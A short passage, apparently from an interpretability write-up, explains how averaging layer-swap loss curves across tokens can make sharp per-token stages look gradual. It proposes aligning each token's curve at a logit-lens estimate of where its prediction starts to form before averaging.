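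Averaging would then flatten even sharp transitions. Suppose that for each token, swapping one particular pair of adjacent layers raises the loss by 0.8 nats, and swapping any other interior pair has no effect. If these pairs are spread evenly over eight positions, the average curve is flat at 0.1 nats across them. If they are spread evenly over twenty, the average is 0.04 nats at each position, and the curve looks like the result of gradual refinement.

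Separate curves for individual tokens would show whether each prediction forms in sharp stages or gradually, but they would be so noisy that a token's most damaging swap would often be due to chance. A better test would first apply the logit lens to the intact model, using logits rather than probabilities, to estimate where each token's prediction starts to form. It would then align the tokens' swap-damage curves at that point and average them. If stages are sharp but occur at different depths for different tokens, the averaged curve should peak at the alignment point. If each token's prediction is refined gradually, the curve should stay smooth.
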